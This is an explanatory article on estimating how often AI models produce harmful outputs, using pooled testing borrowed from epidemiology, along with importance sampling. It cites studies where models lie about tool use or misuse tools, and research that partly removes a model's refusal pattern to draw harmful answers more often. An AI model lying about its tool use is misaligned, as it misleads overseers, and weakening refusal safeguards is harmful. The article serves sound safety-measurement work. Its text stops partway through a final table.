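# Pooled review of AI outputs: can group testing cheaply estimate how often a model does harm?

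## How a rate is inferred from pooled tests

Group testing examines many samples with a single test. A laboratory combines blood from several people, runs one assay on the mixture, and learns whether at least one of them carries an infection. After testing many such groups, it can estimate how common the infection is without learning who has it. Plant scientists and entomologists have estimated infection rates this way since at least the early 1960s. Whether the method also works on the outputs of an AI model is an open question. In that setting, a harmful answer takes the place of the infection, and a person or another model reading the text takes the place of the assay.

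Pooled testing is attractive because harmful outputs are rare. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran an automated analysis of about 1.5 million Claude.ai interactions from one week in December 2025 and found potential for severe "reality distortion" in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations. At a minute per conversation, a person reading conversations at random would need more than twenty hours, on average, to find one such case, and one case is too few to estimate a rate well.

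The harm rate, p, is the share of a model's outputs, in a defined stream of use, that meet a written definition of harmful. A reviewer is a person who reads and judges outputs, and a grader is whatever gives the verdict, whether a reviewer or an AI model. A pool is a set of k outputs (or blood specimens, or mosquitoes) that the grader examines together. The grader gives each pool a single pooled verdict, a yes or no on whether it contains at least one positive, such as a harmful output. Sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the pool contains a positive, and specificity is the probability of a no when it contains none.

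### Finding the positives and estimating their share

*The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations* (Dorfman, 1943) introduced pooled testing to the statistical literature. The United States was screening draftees for syphilis with a separate laboratory test for each man. Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. The laboratory would test the men individually only if the mixture tested positive, since a negative result would clear the whole group.

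With groups of k men and a prevalence of p, the expected number of tests per man is 1/k for the group test, plus the probability 1 − (1 − p)^k that the group is positive and everyone in it needs a retest. At a prevalence of 1%, groups of 11 require about 20% as many tests as individual testing. The saving shrinks as the infection becomes more common. Even the best group size requires 72% as many tests at 15% prevalence, and 99% at 30%. Dorfman's two conditions for the method to be worthwhile were that the prevalence is low and that testing a group is easier or cheaper than testing its members separately. He did not account for errors by the test or its operator, though he thought that less tedious work might reduce them a little.

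Dorfman needed to know which men were infected, since the point was to weed them out. Someone who only wants to know p can skip the retests. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2016), in *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem*, describe identification and estimation as nearly distinct research fields with a common origin. Early work on estimation often studied insects that carry plant diseases. Test plants were scarce and insects plentiful, so researchers put several insects on each plant.

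*binGroup* (Bilder, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) describes a software package for such estimates and includes an experiment of this kind. Researchers placed seven planthoppers on each of 24 maize plants for two days, and two months later three plants had the virus. Nobody could tell which planthoppers had infected them, but the transmission rate could be estimated without knowing this. Three positives in 24 pools of seven give an estimate of about 1.9% per insect.

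Retests are sometimes unavailable. Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021), in *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*, point out that a laboratory running a screening programme may never see the follow-up diagnoses, and that some people refuse them. They therefore estimate prevalence from the pool results alone. A developer asking whether a new model does harm more often than its predecessor also needs to estimate a rate. The developer's engineers may also want to look at the harmful outputs, but that is a separate task with a separate budget.

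### The estimator

Suppose that each output is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and that the grader makes no mistakes. One output is harmless with probability 1 − p. A pool of k outputs gets a "no" only if all k are harmless, which happens with probability

(1 − p)^k.

So the probability of a "yes" is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Now let the grader examine n pools, and let x be the fraction that come back positive. Setting x equal to the probability of a yes and solving for p gives the estimate:

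p̂ = 1 − (1 − x)^(1/k).

Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of p that makes the observed results most probable. When few pools are positive, it is only slightly more than x divided by k. The exponent matters once harmful outputs are common enough for two to share a pool, because that pool gets the same "yes" as a pool with one.

If 2,000 outputs are divided at random into 40 pools of 50 and two pools are positive, then x, the fraction of positive pools, is 0.05. The estimated rate of harmful outputs is 1 − 0.95^(1/50), or about 0.103%, which is roughly one in 975. A grader who judged all 2,000 outputs individually and found two harmful ones would estimate 0.100%.

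How much does the pooling throw away? O'Neill and McLure (2020), in *An Examination of the Generalised Pooled Binomial Distribution and Its Information Properties*, derive the amount of statistical information that each item contributes, and prove that with an error-free test it falls as the pool grows. Putting numbers into their formula shows that for rare events the loss is slight. In pools of 50, at a harm rate of 0.1%, each output still carries about 98% of the information it would carry if judged alone. At 1% the figure is 77%, and at 5% it is 22%, because by then more than nine pools in ten are positive and a further "yes" tells the analyst very little. (How to choose k when p is unknown is a problem that people who survey infections have worked on at length.)

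At the same harm rate, 40 verdicts on single outputs would find no harm about 96 times in 100. Forty pooled verdicts cover 2,000 outputs and estimate the rate nearly as well as 2,000 single verdicts would. If a pooled verdict costs about as much as a single one, pooling is far cheaper, and the whole case for pooled review depends on that condition.

### Standard error, interval and bias

The uncertainty in p̂ comes from the uncertainty in x. A fraction x observed in n pools has a standard error of √(x(1 − x)/n). Carrying that through the formula for p̂ gives

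standard error of p̂ ≈ ((1 − p̂)/k) × √( x / (n(1 − x)) ).

The standard error in the example is about 0.072 percentage points, on an estimate of 0.103%. The usual interval of two standard errors either side would run from below zero to about 0.25%, but a harm rate can't be negative. A better interval uses the binomial distribution of the number of positive pools. Wilson's score interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 16.5% for the share of positive pools. Converting both ends with the formula for p̂ gives a harm rate between 0.028% and 0.36%, with the upper end thirteen times the lower. Judging the 2,000 outputs one by one and finding two harmful would give almost exactly the same range, so the interval is wide because only two positives were found.

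Biggerstaff and Hepworth (2026), in *Confidence Intervals for a Proportion Estimated From Pooled Samples*, compare intervals over dozens of pooling designs and recommend score intervals with a further correction for skewness, the lopsidedness of the distribution when positives are few. In one example, 2,421 mosquitoes were tested in 23 pools, and six pools were positive for yellow fever virus. The interval for the infection rate runs from 1.28 to 5.94 per thousand before the skewness correction and from 1.16 to 5.91 after it. They also find that coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true rate, varies more with the number of pools than with the number of individuals. Coverage is much more erratic with ten pools of 100 than with 144 smaller pools holding the same thousand individuals, which is a reason for auditors to be wary of using only a few very large pools.

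The estimate is also biased upwards. The curve that turns x into p̂ gets steeper as x rises, so a chance excess of positive pools raises the estimate by more than an equal shortfall lowers it. In an extreme case, with 40 pools of 50, the estimate is 7.1% if 39 pools are positive and 100% if all 40 are.

The standard repair for pools of equal size, which Burrows published in 1987, is a small change to the denominator. In place of x, the number of positive pools divided by n, the analyst divides by n + (k − 1)/(2k). This moves the worked example from 0.1025% to 0.1013%, which hardly matters beside an interval that wide. When all 40 pools are positive it turns 100% into 8.5%, which matters a great deal. Haber and colleagues report that with ten pools and a true rate of 10%, Burrows's version had one fifth of the mean squared error of the uncorrected estimate. (Mean squared error is the average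 squared distance from the truth.)

Gart's and Firth's corrections extend the idea to pools of unequal size. Firth's adjusts the equation that the estimate solves, and Biggerstaff and Hepworth note that it is equivalent to Burrows's when the pools are equal. On the yellow fever data, Firth's correction lowers the estimate from 2.88 to 2.80 per thousand.

If the number of pools is fixed in advance, no correction removes the bias entirely. Haber and colleagues show that, with a perfect test, an exactly unbiased estimate exists if testing continues until a set number of pools have come back negative. With an imperfect test, according to *On the construction of unbiased estimators for the group testing problem* (2018), the unbiased estimates fall outside the possible range for some samples. For harm rates well under 1% and several dozen pools, the bias is too small next to the sampling error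 to worry about, and Burrows's correction requires no extra tests.

### When no pool is positive

An audit of a well-behaved model may well find no positive pools. The estimated harm rate is then zero, which is not credible. The useful figure is an upper bound, the largest harm rate at which the audit would still have had a 5% chance of finding no positive pools.

If the grader is perfect, n negative pools of k outputs mean that all N = nk outputs are harmless. If the harm rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^N. Setting that probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Doctors call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read about an operation with no complications,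 and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. By this rule, forty negative pools of 50 outputs put the harm rate below 0.15% with 95% confidence.

The formula depends only on the total number of outputs, not on the pool size. Very large pools therefore seem to give a low bound with few tests. They are also where the method is easiest to abuse, because a grader who missed everything harmful would still report 40 negatives. If the grader catches only half of the pools that contain something harmful, the same 40 negatives support a bound of about 0.31%.

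### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The derivation treats the outputs as independent draws with one common harm rate. Real outputs are not independent, because they come in conversations, from users who repeat themselves and prompts that repeatedly go wrong. Suppose that ten of the 2,000 outputs are harmful and all ten come from one user. If that user's outputs are pooled together, only one pool is positive and the estimate is 0.05%, a tenth of the true rate. Shuffling the outputs before pooling would spread the ten over about nine pools and bring the estimate back to 0.5%. The interval will be too narrow either way, because it doesn't account for the fact that the sample might as easily have missed this user.

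O'Neill and McLure divide the cost of pooled testing into an amount a for obtaining each item and an amount t for running each test, so an item in a pool of k costs a + t/k. Larger pools save money only on t. In a laboratory, t is the cost of the assay, which is the same whether the tube holds one specimen or fifty. The division is much less clear for text, because a reviewer still has to get through all fifty answers somehow. If reading time grows in proportion to k, reading behaves like a and the saving disappears. Since each item also provides less information in a larger pool, the best pool size is then one. A reviewer who has read all fifty answers carefully also knows how many were harmful, so recording only whether any were harmful discards information. Pooled review of text therefore needs a grader who can review a batch faster than the same items one at a time. Crowd-work experiments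 have tested whether people can do this.

The last requirement concerns errors. The simple estimator has no room for them. A more general version needs the sensitivity and specificity of the test as known numbers, and many users of it also take them to be the same at every pool size. Haber, Malinovsky and Albert (2020), in *Is Group Testing Ready for Prime-Time in Disease Identification?*, call both assumptions highly questionable for many medical uses. They write sensitivity and specificity as functions of the pool size, Se(k) and Sp(k), which makes the probability of a positive verdict

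Se(k) − (Se(k) + Sp(k) − 1)(1 − p)^k.

At a harm rate of zero, this reduces to 1 − Sp(k), the false alarm rate. A grader with a specificity of 95% would therefore flag, on average, two clean pools in 40. The worked example also had two positives, so its estimate of 0.103% could have come from a set with no harmful outputs. An analyst who knows both error rates can correct for them, as malaria researchers do, but the rates are hard to measure. For medical screening, Haber and colleagues calculate that a validation study would need too many samples for all but the largest programmes.

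Errors that change with pool size are harder to handle. Pooled sensitivity is the probability that a pool containing a given number of positives tests positive, and dilution is the drop in that probability when a few positives are mixed with many negatives. Dorfman could ignore dilution because, he noted, syphilis tests reacted even to very dilute samples. Brault and colleagues could not ignore it for the coronavirus, because pooling one infected swab with 63 uninfected ones cuts its viral concentration to a 64th, which puts some weak infections below what the machine can detect. Text has no concentration to lower, but sensitivity may still fall when a tired reviewer skims fifty paragraphs for one bad one, or when a language model reads a long input.

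The demands about cost and about errors both concern the single-item assumption, which is that the cost and error rates measured on one item per test still hold when a test covers many items. A developer makes this assumption by timing reviewers or checking an AI grader on single outputs, and then using those figures to plan for pools of fifty.

No published study appears to have run the whole method on AI outputs, so the evidence comes from infection surveys, crowd work, medical labelling, automated grading and platform moderation. Each tests some of these assumptions, mostly one at a time.

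## How rare harmful outputs are, and how they cluster by prompt

The most detailed harm rates so far come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. An AI grader judged only the assistant's final turn in each conversation, so the rates are per turn.

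One of the 20 is "calculator hacking", in which the model runs a web search to do arithmetic. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 turns per 100,000, or about one in 2,800. An earlier forecast, based on regenerating replies to older conversations, was 1.7 per 100,000. Most of the error came from differences between the test environment and the live one, so a harm rate describes the whole deployed system, including its tools.

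Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the rates of the tracked categories span four orders of magnitude. They graded about 100,000 regenerated conversations per model. One event in that many is a rate of 0.001%, but by the rule of three, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to be very likely to appear at least once.

### Turns, messages, conversations and users

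Other published figures use different units. Anthropic's estimate for severe reality distortion is per conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to how the model answers people in distress. The German technology site heise, in *ChatGPT*, reported OpenAI's estimates of how many users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, cite a violation rate from OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks rather than from traffic.

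| Source | Event | Unit | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams and colleagues | Calculator hacking by GPT-5.4 | Final assistant turn | 0.035% |
| Anthropic | Potential for severe reality distortion | Conversation | 0.077% |
| heise, on OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania | Message | 0.01% |
| heise, on OpenAI | Signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly user | 0.07% |
| Kim and colleagues, on OpenAI | Policy violation by GPT-5.2 Thinking | Benchmark query | 0.056% |

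The figures on psychosis and mania describe users, not the model's replies. To get a harm rate from them, we would need to know what share of the replies to those users were bad, and the published numbers aren't enough to determine that share. heise reports that good replies rose from 27% to 92%, which would mean bad ones fell by 89%. OpenAI gives a range of 65–80% for the improvement, so the two figures probably refer to different sets of conversations.

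The same two figures hint at clustering. If a typical user sent 20 messages a week and the signs fell on messages at random, about 0.2% of users would show them in a given week. The reported share is 0.07%, so each affected user would send about three such messages that week.

The choice of unit also affects what a grader can see. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered across several messages. A reviewer who reads those messages separately, in different pools, may find nothing wrong with any of them. The sensible unit is the smallest piece of a record that a grader can judge on its own, which for some harms is a whole conversation.

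At these rates a pooled audit has to be large. The 40 pools of 50 in the earlier example would contain, on average, 0.7 cases of calculator hacking. To bring the standard error down to about a third of the estimate, an audit would need ten expected cases, which would take about 28,000 outputs, or 570 pools. For a harm at 0.001%, the same precision takes a million outputs, or 20,000 pools. No human team will read that many, so pooled review by people is realistic only for harms with rates near the top of the published range.

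### One prompt, ten thousand answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, and added no tricks to get round a model's safeguards. Five safety-trained open models answered each request 10,000 times. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful.

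Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Sampling more answers can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on single answers, but with 10,000 answers per request, Qwen's share was only 63.9%.

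None of these percentages is a harm rate. They count prompts that ever produced a harmful answer, and a prompt that did so once in 10,000 tries counts as much as one that did so every time. The quantity that Angell and colleagues set out to estimate is the probability of a harmful answer to one given prompt c, which they call the query risk, Q(c). The harm rate p over a stream of traffic is the average of Q(c) over all prompts, weighted by how often users send each one:

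p = Σ w(c) Q(c),

where w(c) is the share of traffic that consists of prompt c. A benchmark of harmful requests says a good deal about Q and nothing about w.

Small changes in wording widen the gap. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to be adversarial. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's risk of a harmful answer at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the riskiest paraphrase. The lower estimate is too small to check with 10,000 plain samples, but plain sampling from the riskiest paraphrases did turn up harmful answers quickly. So the average risk across traffic may depend heavily on a few phrasings that an evaluator never thought to try.

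Sheahan and Carroll's experiment shows how much the source of prompts affects measured rates of misbehaviour when little else changes. They ran OpenAI's models on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with recent private traffic. The rates from the old prompts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell whether a new model is 30% worse than its predecessor. Errors were far larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which the old chats hardly contain.

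### Sampling from a worse model

Nearly all the answers that plain sampling draws are harmless. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 0.001% to within a tenth of its value takes about ten million runs. Importance sampling needs fewer runs because it draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure less weight to correct for this.

Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and an altered copy gives the same answer once in 100. Each time the copy produces it, the analyst counts it as a hundredth of a harmful answer. A thousand samples from the copy should contain about ten, which add up to a tenth of an answer in 1,000, or one in 10,000. In general, with k samples x₁ to x_k from the copy, the estimate is

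Q̂(c) = (1/k) Σ [ P(xᵢ | c) / P′(xᵢ | c) ] h(xᵢ),

where P and P′ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to the answer, and h is 1 if the judge calls it harmful and 0 if not.

Angell and colleagues made the copy by partly removing the pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing a request. Removing too little leaves harmful answers rare, while removing too much makes the copy give answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the weights for those answers are erratic. They used a tenth of the requests to tune how much to remove. The estimates generally agreed with those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

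Other researchers have studied even rarer events. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the copy's weights to favour the rare event. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, they report an average gain of more than 800 times over plain sampling, training included. The models were small, and the events were appearances of particular tokens, chosen because their true probabilities could be calculated independently. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They stop it partway through many answers, duplicate those that seem likely to end in harm, drop some of the rest, and adjust the answers' statistical weights so that the total probability stays the same. They prove that the estimate is unbiased.

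These methods can give an estimate of zero for events that do happen. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ over random inputs to small models, and found that importance sampling often never hit the rarest events and returned zero. Yang and colleagues had the same result below about 10⁻⁵ with the method of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores variants of an answer step by step. Such a zero is no better evidence that a model is safe than an audit with no positive pools.

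All the methods that alter or steer how a model generates answers need access to its weights or internal activity, and an outside auditor of a commercial system has neither. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only how prompts are chosen. They generated variants of school mathematics problems, learned which variants caused errors, and sampled those more often. The saving was 156-fold in the best case but less than tenfold in most. The method worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public, but it needs a known distribution of prompts and an answer key.

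Importance sampling also needs many verdicts, as all of these methods do. Angell and colleagues' estimates for a single model took 313,000 judgements, which would take a human reader more than 5,000 hours at a minute each. Only an automatic judge is fast enough, and its mistakes directly affect the estimate. A platform can apply the same weighting to logged content, as Pinterest does for policy violations, but it also needs a model to score the items first. Pooled review is therefore better suited to logged traffic when each verdict takes a lot of time or money. A developer who has the model's weights, a trusted automatic judge and a list of worrying prompts has little reason to use it.

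### Why clustered harm makes the estimate too low

Kim and colleagues' savings were possible because failures cluster. In three pairings of a model with a type of problem, a single value in the problem accounted for 81%, 82% and 86% of errors. The small open model gpt-oss-20b, for instance, repeatedly failed when a fraction in the question was 2/7. These were arithmetic errors, not harms, and the researchers counted a failure only when most of the repeated answers were wrong, which filters out one-off slips and makes the clustering look stronger. But the StrongREJECT results also cluster, with some wordings thousands of times riskier than others.

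*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving each prompt its own probability of a bad answer and treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent. Across the whole set of prompts, however, answers are far from independent, because those to the same prompt share its probability. Suppose 1% of prompts draw a harmful answer 5% of the time, and the other 99% do so one time in a million. The overall harm rate is about 0.05%. But if one answer to a prompt is harmful, the prompt is almost certainly one of the bad 1%, so the next answer to it has about a 5% chance of being harmful, a hundred times the average.

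If each pool holds 50 answers to the same prompt, a pool from a bad prompt is positive 92% of the time. Only one pool in a hundred comes from a bad prompt, so about 0.93% of pools are positive, compared with 2.5% if every pool mixed answers to 50 unrelated prompts. The basic estimator turns 0.93% into a harm rate of 0.019%, well under half the true 0.05%. The estimate is too low because the chance that a pool is negative, (1 − q)^k, is a convex function of the pool's own harm rate q. Varying q from pool to pool while its average stays fixed can therefore only raise the share of negative pools, which lowers the estimate.

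In a disease-testing study, *Pool testing on random and natural clusters of individuals*, Baccini, Rocco and colleagues (2021) simulated the same effect on a larger scale. They divided a simulated population of 10,000, with 1% infected, into 1,000 pools of ten. With random pools, 96 were positive on average. With pools that followed natural groups such as families or school classes, and an average of five infected people in each affected group, only 20.5 were positive. This helped with their goal of saving tests, but it makes the basic formula underestimate prevalence. The formula gives 1.00% for the random pools, 0.21% for the natural ones, and 0.12% for their most clustered case, which had nine infected people per affected group.

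### What shuffling repairs

Shuffling the outputs before pooling removes this bias, as it did in the earlier example of ten harmful outputs from one user. In *Correlation Improves Group Testing*, Wan, Zhang and Frazier (2021) prove that when pools are drawn at random from a very large population, the members of a pool become independent under mild conditions, even if people in the population infect one another. Likewise, if an auditor draws each output separately and at random from billions of messages, every draw has the same probability p of being harmful, however unevenly harm is spread across prompts and users.

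Shuffling outputs among the pools can't make a sample resemble the traffic if the sample arrives in blocks, such as one afternoon's logs or a benchmark with many answers per prompt. With the same mix of prompts as before, an audit of 10,000 outputs has a 0.7% chance of finding no harm if each output answers a separately drawn prompt. If the outputs are 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the chance is 36%, mostly because the sample may easily contain no bad prompt. When the audit finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03%, below the true rate of 0.05%. With only 100 prompts, a bound that should fail at most one time in 20 would therefore fail more than one time in three.

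Shuffling also hides clustering, because a positive pool no longer shows which user or prompt was responsible. Reviewers can still detect it by splitting the users at random into, say, ten groups, shuffling and pooling within each group, and comparing the ten estimates. If the estimates differ much more than the standard error formula predicts, harm is concentrated in a few users, and the spread between groups measures the uncertainty better than the formula does.

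Pooling can't make up for traffic missing from the sample, however the pools are arranged. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programmers' direct use of the models, OpenAI's coding product, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, and they say their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

Work by AI agents raises a further problem because each step depends on the ones before it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes such work from its reliability model because memory and tool use break the assumption that tasks are independent. An auditor can get nearly independent outputs by treating each whole run as one output, but a run can be hundreds of pages long, so a pool of 50 would be too long to skim.

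### When keeping clusters together helps

Everything so far assumes a grader who never misses a positive pool. If dilution can hide positives, clustering helps, because a pool with five positives is easier to catch than a pool with one. In laboratory tests, Baccini and colleagues could detect a very weak coronavirus sample mixed with four negative ones, but not with nine. Two stronger samples were still detectable among 29 negatives. The researchers suggest that pooling natural groups could make up for weak samples, since several infected people would often share a pool.

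Wan and colleagues prove a version of this. When infection is rare and a test is more likely to detect a higher concentration of virus, pools of related people have higher sensitivity than random pools of the same size. The effect depends on how often contacts infect each other, and the paper cites a pooled estimate of 16.6% for the chance that an infected person passes the coronavirus to a given household member. It also describes a large observational study in Israel, where people from the same social circles often ended up in the same pool. Laboratories there detected weak samples that they would probably have missed without a strong sample in the same pool.

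For estimating a rate, this advantage is usually too small to offset the loss of positive pools. Suppose a grader catches 60% of pools with a single positive and 95% of pools with about five. In Baccini and colleagues' simulated population, random pools would then yield about 58 positive results, and natural pools about 19. The positive natural pools would contain 95 of the 100 infected people, compared with 60 for the positive random pools, so natural pools are much better for finding cases. But the basic formula would estimate the prevalence at 0.20% from the natural pools and 0.59% from the random ones, and the true prevalence is 1%.

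A safety team that wants to find harmful conversations should therefore pool each user's outputs together, while a team that wants to estimate the harm rate should shuffle outputs across users and correct for the harmful pools its graders miss. To make that correction, the team needs to know how often graders flag a pool with one harmful output among dozens of harmless ones, which is the most common kind of harmful pool after shuffling.

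## Estimating infection rates across four orders of magnitude

An auditor starting on a new model may not know whether its harm rate is closer to 1% or 0.001%, and a pool size that suits the first rate is far too small for the second. Epidemiologists had the same problem in 2020, as coronavirus infections rose from almost nothing to a large share of some populations. The strongest case that pooling can handle such a range is *Using viral load and epidemic dynamics to optimize pooled testing* (2021), in which Cleary, Hay and colleagues estimated infection rates from 0.02% to 20% with a few dozen tests, mostly in simulation.

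### A simulated epidemic and 48 tests

The simulated epidemic spread through 12.5 million people, starting from 100 infections. At its peak, 26.5% of the population carried a detectable amount of virus. Each infected person's viral load rose and fell along a curve fitted to measurements from nine patients in a Munich hospital. On each day of the epidemic, the researchers drew random samples of people and pooled their swabs. Each pool held 48, 96, 192 or 384 swabs, and each survey used 6, 12, 24 or 48 pools, so the smallest survey covered 288 people and the largest 18,432.

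The test was PCR, which roughly doubles the amount of viral genetic material in each cycle. The result is the number of cycles needed to detect the virus, so a low number means a lot of virus. Mixing one infected swab with 47 clean ones dilutes the virus 48-fold, which adds about 5.6 cycles because 2 to the power of 5.6 is about 48.

The estimator works from these readings. For a pool of k swabs with reading y, the probability that exactly j of them are infected is proportional to

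C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j) × f_j(y),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j swabs from k, and f_j(y) is the likelihood of the reading when j swabs are infected. To find f_j, the researchers drew j viral loads at random from simulated patients, added them up and converted the total into a reading. They did this 10,000 times for each j. The estimation then starts from a guess at p, calculates the expected number of infected swabs in every pool, and divides the total by the number of people to get a better guess. It repeats this until p stops changing. If the machine gave only a yes or a no and made no mistakes, the same procedure would lead to the basic formula for yes-or-no pools.

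The claimed range shrank over successive drafts. In May 2020, Cleary and colleagues reported that 48 pools of 192 gave very accurate estimates of infection rates from 0.005% to 30%. The estimates can't be very accurate at 0.005%, because a sample of 9,216 people would contain 0.46 infected people on average, and 63% of such samples would contain none. The published range is 0.02% to 20%. A late draft still described this as "at least four orders of magnitude", but it spans only three. The published abstract gives only the two end points.

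Even 0.02% is a generous figure for the lowest prevalence these surveys can estimate accurately. At that rate, the largest survey would include 3.7 infected people on average, so chance alone would give the estimate a standard error of 52% of the true value, however good the test. The late draft also describes 24 pools of 96 as accurate down to 0.05%, but at that prevalence about a third of such surveys would include nobody infected. The researchers' rule of thumb was that estimates are most accurate when the prevalence is above one divided by the sample size, so that the sample contains more than one infected person on average. A survey that barely meets this condition can distinguish 0.05% from 1% but not from 0.1%.

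The paper also claims a saving of up to 400 times compared with testing everyone in the sample individually. That is roughly the size of the largest pool, 384 people (18,432 people divided by 48 tests). The comparison is fair at low prevalence, because at 0.02% a yes-or-no test on a pool of 384 carries about as much information as 370 individual tests. It is unfair at 20%, since nobody would need to test 18,432 people when individual tests on 400 would give a standard error of two percentage points.

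### What the viral quantity adds

A person who reads a pool of answers and says yes or no gives much less information than a PCR machine, which also measures the quantity of virus. The figures below show how much of the range of infection rates could still be estimated without that quantity. They are for the largest survey, 48 pools of 384, and assume an error-free yes-or-no test.

| Prevalence | Infected people expected | Standard error from sampling alone, as a share of the rate | Positive pools expected | Chance that all 48 are positive |
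| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 3.7 | 52% | 3.5 | About 0 |
| 0.1% | 18 | 23% | 15 | About 0 |
| 1% | 184 | 7% | 47 | 36% |
| 20% | 3,686 | 1.5% | 48 | About 100% |

When every pool is positive, the basic formula returns 100% whatever the true rate, a problem called saturation. With pools of 384, this is a serious risk above a prevalence of about 0.7%, which is near the middle of the published range on a logarithmic scale. Estimates in the upper half of the range therefore depend on the amount of virus in each pool. A pool with 77 infected swabs usually contains more virus than a pool with ten, because it is more likely to include somebody near the peak of infection. Viral loads vary so widely between people that a single reading is weak evidence of the number infected, but 48 readings together narrow the estimate. With pools of 48, positive or negative results alone are enough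 up to a prevalence of about 6%.

At low infection rates the quantity adds very little, since almost every positive pool contains just one infected swab. The laboratory part of the study illustrates this with seeded pools, to which a known number of confirmed positives have been added. The researchers distributed 24 positive swabs at random among 48 pools of 48, for a true prevalence of 1.04%. Their estimator gave 0.87%, with a 95% interval of 0.52% to 1.37%.

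They also published the result for each pool, so the estimate can be redone without the quantities. The 24 swabs had landed in 19 pools, of which 16 tested positive, one was inconclusive and two were missed because of dilution. Sixteen positive pools out of 48 give 0.84% by the basic formula, with a Wilson interval of 0.51% to 1.33%. Counting the inconclusive pool as positive gives 0.91%. The simple estimator agrees almost exactly with the elaborate one.

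This makes the experiment reassuring for yes-or-no pooling. Cleary and colleagues also took the result as evidence that their viral-load model, fitted to German patients, works on swabs from another continent, but it is weak evidence for that because the estimate comes out the same without the viral loads. The laboratory ran only 19 of the 48 tests and recorded the other 29 pools as negative because they contained no positive swabs, so the experiment could not have produced a false alarm. Nobody checked the estimates near 20% outside the simulation.

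An AI grader could give each pool a score, similar to a viral quantity, instead of a yes or no. To estimate f_j for the scores, the auditor would have to grade many pools seeded with one, two, three or more harmful outputs, and probably repeat this for each new model. In the simulation, estimates were better when the viral loads used for calibration came from the same phase of the epidemic, growth or decline, as the survey. For harms as rare as one in 1,000, a score would add little information beyond a yes or no in pools of up to a few hundred.

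### The best pool size for a yes or no

Each item contributes less information as the pool grows. But a reviewer can give only a limited number of verdicts, so the information per verdict matters more here. Its standard measure is Fisher information, I. The standard error of the estimate from n pools is about 1/√(nI), so quadrupling the information halves the error.

To find I, start with the probability of a positive pool, P = 1 − (1 − p)^k. For any yes-or-no result, the Fisher information is the square of the rate at which P changes with p, divided by P(1 − P). The rate of change is k(1 − p)^(k − 1), and after cancelling,

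I = k²(1 − p)^(k − 2) / (1 − (1 − p)^k).

For a small p, this is close to λ²/(e^λ − 1) divided by p², where λ = kp is the expected number of positives in a pool. The expression rises from zero to a peak at λ = 1.59, where about 80% of pools are positive, and then falls steeply. The peak is above 50%, the point where a pool's result is hardest to predict, because precision depends on how strongly P responds to a change in p, compared with the chance variation in the share of positive pools. The response is strongest at about λ = 1, where 63% of pools are positive. It then weakens, but the chance variation shrinks proportionally faster until λ = 1.59, so precision keeps improving up to that point.

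The best pool size for estimation is about 1.59/p, or 15 at a rate of 10%, 159 at 1% and about 1,600 at 0.1%. Dorfman's best group size at 1% was 11, because he had to retest everyone in a positive group. *Group testing as a strategy for the epidemiologic monitoring of COVID-19* (2020) reports that the best size at a prevalence of 3% is about 50, and that pooling divides the number of tests by 20. It also notes that the optimum is broad, so a laboratory can use a smaller pool and collect fewer samples without losing much precision.

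The curve is much less forgiving of pools that are too large:

| Pool size, compared with the best | Positives expected per pool | Information per verdict, compared with the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tenth | 0.16 | 23% |
| Half | 0.80 | 80% |
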